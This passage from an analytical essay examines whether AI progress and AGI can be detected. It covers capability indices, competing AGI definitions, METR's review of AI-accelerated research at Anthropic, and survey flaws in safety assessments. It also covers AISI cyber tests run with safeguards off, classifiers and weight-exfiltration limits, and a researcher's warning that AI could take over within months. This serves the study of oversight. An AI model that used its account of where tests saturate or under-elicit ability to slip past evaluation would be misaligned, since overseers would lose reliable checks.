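The logistic curve explains how such a large error can occur while the general index stays close to its trend. When a model's predicted score on a benchmark is near 50%, a small error in its predicted ability causes a large error in that score. Claude Fable 5.2 was about 6 points above Epoch AI's trend line. If the forecast score was 50%, those 6 points would raise it to 71% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.15, and to 86% on one with a slope of 0.30. A small error in forecasting the index can therefore lead to a large error in forecasting when models will master a particular kind of problem.

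The practical effects of a higher score can be just as uneven. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers from METR's findings at Anthropic that a moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in the amount of useful research work AI could do. This may be because a model that scores only a few points higher can finish jobs the previous one left almost done, so people no longer need to step in.

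An average also hides differences among a model's abilities, as the near tie between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra showed. A forecast of the index, like a forecast of loss, would therefore be the same for a model that improved mainly at mathematics and one that improved mainly at hacking.

The optimists are therefore right that developers can often forecast the general level of the best models some months ahead, as long as training methods don't change much. This is a serious objection to the claim that companies have no idea how strong their next model will be, but not to the second premise's narrower claim that scale doesn't determine which abilities a model will have.

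The index is least useful for abilities that no model yet has. If some models pass a test and others fail, the fitting program can estimate the test's difficulty and predict when later models will pass. But when every model fails, as they all did when METR asked them for useful new evaluations, the data show only that the task is too hard for current models. The task's difficulty could be 5 points above the best model or 50. At the present rate, models would take about four months to gain 5 points and about three and a half years to gain 50.

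## Whether AGI could arrive unnoticed

The argument that scaling is blind ends with the premise that AGI could arrive undetected. A developer might build it without realising, or realise and tell nobody. Outsiders might find out too late to do anything. Or everyone might see the same results and disagree about whether they amounted to AGI. Evidence from 2026 suggests that companies notice large advances in their own models, but that outsiders learn of them late and can't agree on what they mean.

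### What would count as detection

Nobody can detect AGI without deciding what to look for, and the main definitions call for quite different evidence.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares AI systems with skilled adults. A system is "Competent" if it at least matches the median skilled adult, "Expert" if it matches the top 10%, and "Virtuoso" if it matches the top 1%. To earn a general rating, it must reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues thought general competence came closest to what most people meant by AGI, and placed ChatGPT one level below it.

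"Levels of AGI" rates systems by what they can do, whether or not they have been deployed, so a developer could in principle detect AGI before releasing it. But the paper does not specify a list of tasks, so two testers could agree on every score and still give different ratings because one gave more weight to programming and the other to negotiation.

*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It lists ten broad abilities drawn from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, reading and writing, vision, speed and the storage of new long-term memories. Each ability is worth 10%, and a model needs 100% to count as AGI.

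François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argues that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer with enough practice data can train a system to do almost any task well. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills from limited experience. The early ARC puzzles show a few pairs of coloured grids and ask the solver to work out the rule that turns one into the other. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions. By Chollet's criterion, AGI will be here when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, and he doesn't treat a high score on ARC as proof of it.

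OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Evidence from real work is hard to dispute, but anyone who judged AGI by its effect on jobs would have to wait for a company to release the model and for thousands of employers to reorganise around it.

| Definition | What would count as detection | Earliest it could happen |
|---|---|---|
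| Performance levels (Morris and colleagues) | Matching the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | After training, once testers agree on the tasks |
| Scored profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 100% across ten human abilities | After training |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | Nobody can write tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI | After many failed attempts to write such tasks |
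| Economic replacement (OpenAI) | AI outperforms people at most paid work | For evidence from jobs, after wide use |

### Two definitions applied to current models

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. OpenAI later reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who took a high score as proof of AGI would have concluded within the year that AGI had arrived.

AGI has not arrived by Chollet's criterion, because even the best models still consistently fail some of the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam. But the gap is shrinking, since these models already outscore individual human testers on a single try.

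Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

Their scale can't measure progress in an area where a model already has full marks. A model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would get the same 10% for mathematics as GPT-5. A model that couldn't store new memories would score at most 90%, however much original science it did. The profile is well suited to detecting AI with the full range of human abilities, but less useful for detecting powerful AI that lacks some of them.

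### Statements that AGI is already here

Some people declared in 2026 that AGI had arrived. In January the investment firm Sequoia Capital published *2026: This is AGI*, which defines AGI as the ability to figure things out. In February the journal Nature published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, in which the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors answered yes. They argue that general intelligence doesn't require a humanlike mind, nor perfection or mastery of every subject, which no person has. They say current models qualify by the standards people apply to one another.

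A common reply is that models still can't do some of the things that matter most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as AI designing and developing its own successor without human help, and states that "we are not there yet". After studying Anthropic's research in the autumn, METR agreed that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Epoch AI found that no model met its staff standard on any of Epoch's own tasks.

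These replies don't refute Chen and colleagues, who use a different standard for AGI. Each side could accept every test result the other cites, so more testing alone would not settle the dispute. People already disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and they would probably still disagree after much larger advances.

### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky predicted this sort of disagreement in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. People look to others to judge whether there is an emergency, so when everyone tries to appear calm, they all conclude that nothing is wrong.

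A fire alarm lets people leave a building without feeling foolish, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky argued that no event before AGI itself would give people the same shared signal that AGI is coming. Experts judge how far off a breakthrough is by how hard the work feels with today's tools, and it may feel hard until shortly before somebody succeeds. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903.

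Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. If experts won't say in advance what would surprise them, no result can show that they were wrong. Yudkowsky made much the same point in 2026, when he complained about OpenAI's loss chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear where.

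Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). Grace doubted that alarms work mainly by creating common knowledge, and pointed out that people often act on a growing danger without one. Evidence accumulates, respected people speak up, and concern gradually stops being embarrassing. Smaller signals, such as surveys of experts, can add to this, and people can deliberately create more of them.

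Yudkowsky's prediction that no single event will bring agreement is convincing. Grace's reply weakens his further claim that disagreement will lead to inaction, since governments and companies often act while experts still disagree. But smaller signals take time to build up, and they help only if people outside the AI companies can see them.

### Whether there is a moment to miss

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that it is misguided to look for a moment when AGI arrives. Nuclear weapons had an unmistakable first test and immediate consequences, but they see no level of AI capability that would have either. Before a new technology changes the economy, companies have to build products around it, retrain staff and reorganise their work, which usually takes decades. Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish an AI system's capability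 from its power, which depends on what people allow it to control. Society can limit that control however well the system scores on tests.

If they are right, failing to notice the day AGI arrived would not matter much. Their argument is strong for sectors such as medicine or law, where adoption is slow and many people have to approve a change. It is weaker for AI research, where the company that builds the model is also its first user. Anthropic doesn't have to find customers or wait for a regulator before its researchers start using a new model.

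Because AI progress is uneven, any single date for AGI's arrival is partly arbitrary. Suppose AI reaches human level in ten abilities, gaining one each year from 2022 to 2031. Someone who thinks AGI requires half of them would date it to 2026, and someone who thinks it requires all ten would date it to 2031, though neither has overlooked anything. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin make a similar point about children, who acquire language over several years, from single syllables to real conversation. Parents can't name the day their child learned to talk, but they do notice that it has happened.

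So if AGI means broad ability, there may be no single moment of arrival to miss. But in the same example, people could miss an important change. If an AI system needed only the first four abilities to do most AI research, it could do that in 2025, and anyone waiting for all ten would be six years late. A scale that averaged the ten would read 40% at the time, which would not stand out.

AGI going unnoticed is therefore a smaller danger than AI crossing some narrower threshold, such as greatly speeding up AI research, while people watch its overall capability.

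### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

The most thorough recent attempt to detect a threshold of this kind is METR's assessment of AI's effect on research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. The data covered unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to try those models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

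Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects only uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

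When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR's two explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and were now trying far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck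 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

A doubling on the index could reflect a ninefold increase in research labour inside the company, according to an estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Capability grows through training compute and through better methods. If each supplied half of past progress, and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, tripling the pace at which methods improve takes nine times as much labour.

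Cotra gives a range of roughly four to nine times, then suggests about ten because the easiest ideas get used up. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain. Even half that increase would dramatically change how a company does research, but anyone watching benchmarks would see a moderate bend in a trend.

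Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR listed the kinds of evidence Anthropic had redacted, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

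METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR therefore has a reason to be mild, which makes its criticisms of Anthropic more credible than its praise.

### A threshold that people read differently

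Anthropic had defined a warning sign in advance, a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold when capabilities are improving, or are about to improve, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the acceleration.

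Even with a definition this specific, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had met it. According to Brinsa, the company's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, but the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

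METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also said the public document "overall understates" the acceleration. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

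The public measurements can't establish whether the true figure is above or below two, because the estimate is 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also compared recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much, which could be a higher bar.

This is evidence against the claim that developers don't know what is happening in their own labs. Anthropic was tracking the right quantity, and its figure was close to METR's. But it could not measure that quantity precisely enough to say whether it had crossed its own threshold, and the public statement was more confident than the private evidence supported. If the July models did cross the early warning threshold, nearly four months passed before outsiders could read METR's view that this was plausible.

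The reaction to the assessment supports both sides of the argument about fire alarms. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people revising their forecasts because of it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. As Grace would expect, a credible report changed many people's minds without a disaster, but many others remained sceptical.

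In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised that the findings had surprised so many people, since the companies had been saying similar things for some time. People with the same information still disagreed about how urgent it was, as Yudkowsky would expect.

### The lag between internal and public models

When a model is widely used, outsiders can check the developer's claims against the work it does. METR (2026) relied on this when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR judged the company's evidence inadequate, partly because a staff survey was small and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. It still accepted the conclusion, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field supported it. A lack of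 public reports would not be evidence about a model that only a company's employees can use.

Anthropic's December charts include three such models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives their scores on the company's capability index.

| Model | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Public | 169.9 |
| August 2026 model | Internal only | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Public | 179.4 |
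| September 2026 model | Internal only | 181.8 |
| November 2026 model | Internal only | 186.3 |

The November model is the strongest that Anthropic uses internally, and it scores 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. The internal models' scores rose by 10.5 points between August and November, so at that pace the gap is about two months of progress. Error in the scores could explain the September model's 2.4-point lead over Fable 5.2, but it is less likely to explain the November model's lead.

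Rival companies face the same problem. An unreleased OpenAI model from November has a loss of 0.732 on OpenAI's own code, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but Anthropic has no capability score for the unreleased model.

People who track only public models can miss a change in the pace of progress as well as the current level of capability. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue for a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the usual rate. That argument is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included. METR put both kinds of model on one timeline by using the date when most Anthropic employees gained access to each model.

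A lag of a couple of months matters mainly because employees can use internal models to build their successors. By the time outsiders test a model, the company may already have used it to make a better one. Faster progress would also widen the gap in ability between internal and public models. If capabilities improved twice as fast and the delay stayed the same, the gap would double.

### Measures of AI-led research

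Anthropic has proposed that companies publish three measurements: how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate their compute. In the first set of its own figures, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

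A figure like this has two advantages over a benchmark. It covers models that the company has not released, and it tracks a change that many people consider dangerous. It could also serve as one of Grace's smaller signals, because the public could watch it rise.

But its meaning depends on what counts as leading and on how the company divides research into tasks. Suppose a project consists of nine routine experiments and one decision about which direction to pursue. If AI runs the experiments and a person makes the decision, AI leads 90% of the project by number of tasks, but the person still controls its direction. If AI also took over the decision, the figure would rise by only ten percentage points, though this could be the most important change.

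Outsiders also need a way to verify the figures. Compute allocation is one of the three proposed measurements, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of its compute split between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic says it plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has made a similar commitment.

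Amodei has also suggested a cooling-off period, in which a company would wait a few days after training a new frontier model before using it for capabilities research. This would address the lag, because evaluators could examine a model before it helped build the next one. It would work only for abilities they could detect in that time. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying the pace of research, a broader question than whether one model is dangerous, and its plausible range still ran from 1.3 to 3.

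## Decisions made on uncertain measurements

Companies have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone can study it as thoroughly as METR studied Anthropic's research. Engineers often face similar uncertainty and usually leave a safety margin. For example, a builder who is unsure how strong a beam is will use a thicker one. For AI, that means treating a model as dangerous until tests show that it isn't. Poor measurement makes development reckless only if companies don't do this or lack safeguards strong enough to justify going ahead.

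### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a policy in which a company names dangerous capabilities in advance and commits to testing for them. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. One capability that companies name is giving people with only basic technical training significant help in making a biological weapon. If a model has the capability, the company must add safeguards. Some frameworks specify the safeguards beforehand, while others require the company to assess how much risk remains after adding them.

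Companies test for a dangerous capability in several ways. They can compare the new model with an older one they already consider safe, although this can't show that a model stronger than all its predecessors is safe. They can test for a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, meaning that attackers usually fail without it. They can also have novices attempt a stand-in for the dangerous task, some with the model's help and some without.

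These tests are much better at ruling a capability out than at confirming it, because they are usually easier than the real task. A model that fails an easier task would probably fail the real one, provided the testers have brought out its full ability, but a model that passes might still fail the real one.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. A model with the capability would pass the company's test 99% of the time. The table shows how the company's estimate should change after the test, depending on how often models without the capability also pass.

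| Pass rate of models without the capability | Chance of the capability after a fail | Chance of the capability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 60% | 0.3% | 15% |
| 95% | 2% | 10% |

In the bottom row, the test is saturated. The new model will almost certainly pass, and the company will think there is a 10% chance of danger, as it did before the test.

By July 2026, many hacking tests had already become too easy for AI systems. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one security firm's AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. A company whose tests are too easy for its model can write a harder test, rely on its staff's judgement, or act as though the model has the capability being tested.

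### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a finding

Anthropic acted as though the capability was present when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, and all its earlier models had used level 2, the baseline. The policy required the stricter level 3 if a model reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

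Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the decision that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed level 3. The concern was that the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Kaplan said the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, but that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

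Level 3 added classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers as they happen and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers and added more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's parameters. The parameters are so large that copying them under this limit would take a long time, making a thief easier to catch.

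This case supports the view that poor measurement calls only for wider margins. Anthropic had expected since Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it might soon need the protections, so it had them ready in time. The protections required moderately more computing and sometimes blocked legitimate requests, but Anthropic could remove them if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

A company also has to check that its safeguards work. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifier coverage. The company then raised its assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons.

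### Claude Opus 4.6: staff judgement in place of tests

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the hardest question was whether the model could do AI research. A model would cross the threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. Anthropic had set scores below which it would rule this out, but its *System Card* (2026) states that Opus 4.6 had "roughly reached" them.

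In one test, the model had to make a piece of code run faster on AI chips. Anthropic had set the limit at a 300-fold speed-up, which it equated with 40 hours of expert work. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the system card's result of 427-fold, which the model reached with a new scaffold. This was more than double its result with the standard scaffold. If Anthropic had used only the standard scaffold, it would have recorded a speed-up below 214-fold and could have counted the test as evidence that the model was safe.

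With most of its tests saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It also reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

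In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR objected to the survey's answer options as well as its size and the miscounted answer. The most reassuring option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen it and the survey would have looked unanimous. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%.

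METR also thought the survey could nudge employees towards low answers. Employees were told that their responses would help decide whether the model needed the next safety level, and a key table of questions covered capabilities "we don't expect to see". Only employees whose answers implied higher risk received follow-up questions. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these employees hard, but it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

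Anthropic's question may also have been too narrow. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without fully replacing any researcher. If models wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results, progress could be much faster even if people still chose the direction.

Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's standard was to rule the capability out, so even a 10% chance should have meant the standard was not met. He still thought releasing Opus 4.6 with level 3 protections was correct, but he believed the process was breaking down. Peter Barnett of MIRI went further, saying Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to pause development temporarily.

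In Anthropic's partial defence, a wrong answer on the threshold would have changed little about what its policy required. Crossing the threshold would have required level 3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from a model with harmful goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic had already promised to write reports to this standard for every frontier model stronger than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to depend on subjective judgements. It published the report for Opus 4.6 within days of the model's release.

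It would have mattered more for what Anthropic told the public about risk. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's admission in the system card that it was in "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult". In the same month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described Opus 4.6 as "far from" able to fully automate research in key fields and rated the risk as very low. Fully automating a field is harder than replacing one junior researcher, so both statements could be true. But METR notes that Anthropic's argument for low overall risk rested on the model's inability to replace entry-level researchers, which the company had found hard to establish.

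The outside evidence that persuaded METR came partly from months of public use, so Anthropic could not have had it when it released the model. METR's review appeared on 8 May, about three months after the release. The conclusion was probably right, but Anthropic had not shown this when it had to decide whether to release the model.

### A large change that testing detected

Testing worked better when OpenAI's Astra models became much stronger at hacking. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out its highest risk level, "Critical", for an upcoming model called Astra. A model can reach this level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring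 all use of the model as an agent.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested the models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. A model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

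| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview is the first model to solve an easier network |
| July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out "Critical" for Astra |
| 10–13 November | AISI tests GPT-6.2 Astra before its release |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and rates it "Critical" |
| 1 December | AISI publishes its results |

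AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra four days before its release, but the public did not see the result until two weeks afterwards. The release date comes from *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), and the test dates come from *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The delay was longer for GPT-6 Astra, which outside researchers were already using in October. OpenAI knew about the danger before either release and warned of it in August, almost four months before AISI published.

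Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more access than intended. The result therefore doesn't mean that anyone can use the public model to break into a real company. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or better prompts.

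The change from no successes to complete success probably makes the improvement look more sudden than it was. Breaking into the network is a long task with no partial credit, and scores on such tasks can jump even when the underlying ability rises more gradually. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside testing company Irregular, found large but less dramatic gains over GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on Irregular's easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on its hard ones, and neither model solved any in the hardest group.

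AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for much longer, but the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. The test can still measure whether later models are faster or cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. But AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The test can't measure how much harder a network the models could handle, so although it detected this large change, it may largely miss the next one.

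### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have partly avoided the problem of measuring capability by using training compute instead. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. METR's *Notes* lists these laws alongside a newer Illinois law on frontier developers.

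Compute has clear advantages as a legal test. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a regulator can check it against records without having to bring out a model's full ability. A compute threshold can also be a simple way to choose which models deserve closer testing, as long as the most capable models are above it. It need not settle whether a model is dangerous.

Better training methods weaken this link. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model trained just under a threshold of 10^26 operations will match one that would have needed 6 × 10^26 a year earlier. The capability a company can reach without crossing a fixed legal threshold therefore keeps rising.

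Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so they probably fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, even though some were among the strongest in the world. Anthropic publishes safety assessments for its models anyway, but another company might not. Some of these models probably still exceed the EU's lower threshold.

Lawmakers could lower the threshold each year. To keep up with sixfold annual gains, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 5 × 10^23 after three years, which would bring in many small developers. California limits the burden by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The AI Act also lets the European Commission change the threshold or designate a model below it, based on evidence such as benchmark results and user numbers. This flexibility helps, but it requires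 the Commission to judge capability, which the threshold was meant to avoid.

Thresholds on training compute also leave out the compute used to run a model. MIRI found that extra compute at that stage can substitute for training compute, which gives companies another way to reach a given level of performance without exceeding the threshold. A law could instead cover companies based on their total spending on AI research, which would be harder to avoid by training one model more efficiently.

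### Slowing down or learning from use

People who want companies to slow down argue that nobody should build a stronger system until they can tell whether the current one is dangerous. The alternative is to continue with wider safety margins, which may have to be very wide. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that, within a few months, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for models' time horizon on hacking tasks from 8 months to 4.7. Over half a year, the horizon would grow 1.7-fold at the older rate and 2.4-fold at the newer one.

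The margin also has to cover abilities that testers fail to bring out. AISI's estimate of leading models' time horizons rose sevenfold when it gave them a larger token budget. A company that allowed for this difference and six months of growth at the newer rate would need a 17-fold margin. If a model's measured time horizon were two hours, the company would have to prepare for a model that could complete 34-hour tasks. With a margin that wide, almost every new frontier model would count as potentially dangerous.

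That is manageable if good safeguards exist, as they did for Claude Opus 4, because the company can apply them to every model and accept the drawbacks. If they don't exist, the company's only way to leave a safety margin is to wait. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it expected to need much stronger safeguards once AI could dramatically speed up AI progress, but it had not yet worked them out in detail. The case for slowing down is therefore much stronger for automated AI research than for dangers that companies already know how to limit.

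Anthropic argued in its February risk report that continuing its work would do society more good than harm, because staying at the frontier lets it do useful things, such as informing the public about AI. But the argument depended on the company's view that the risks were low, so it was only as reliable as the measurements behind that view.

Opponents of a slowdown reply that more time would not by itself reveal what a model can do. People discover many abilities by using models, and a pause would prevent them from using new ones. The Frontier Model Forum writes in its report that observing earlier models in use can help people understand their capabilities and how well safeguards work. When METR judged Opus 4.6, for example, it had learned something from months of public use that it had not learned from Anthropic's survey.

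Staged release is a compromise in which a company first gives a model to a small group and widens access as evidence comes in. OpenAI offers the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer restrictions on hacking only to security professionals it has approved, and monitors their use. This lets defenders find weaknesses and gives OpenAI a chance to withdraw access if something goes wrong. Staged release works best when early harm is small, visible and reversible. A person who gets help with a weapon won't report it, and a company can't take back model parameters once someone has copied them.

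Staged release offers little protection against automated AI research because a company's own employees are usually the first users, as they were with Opus 4.6. Amodei's proposed cooling-off period would extend staged release to use inside the company, and it would offer more protection if outside evaluators were present from the first day.
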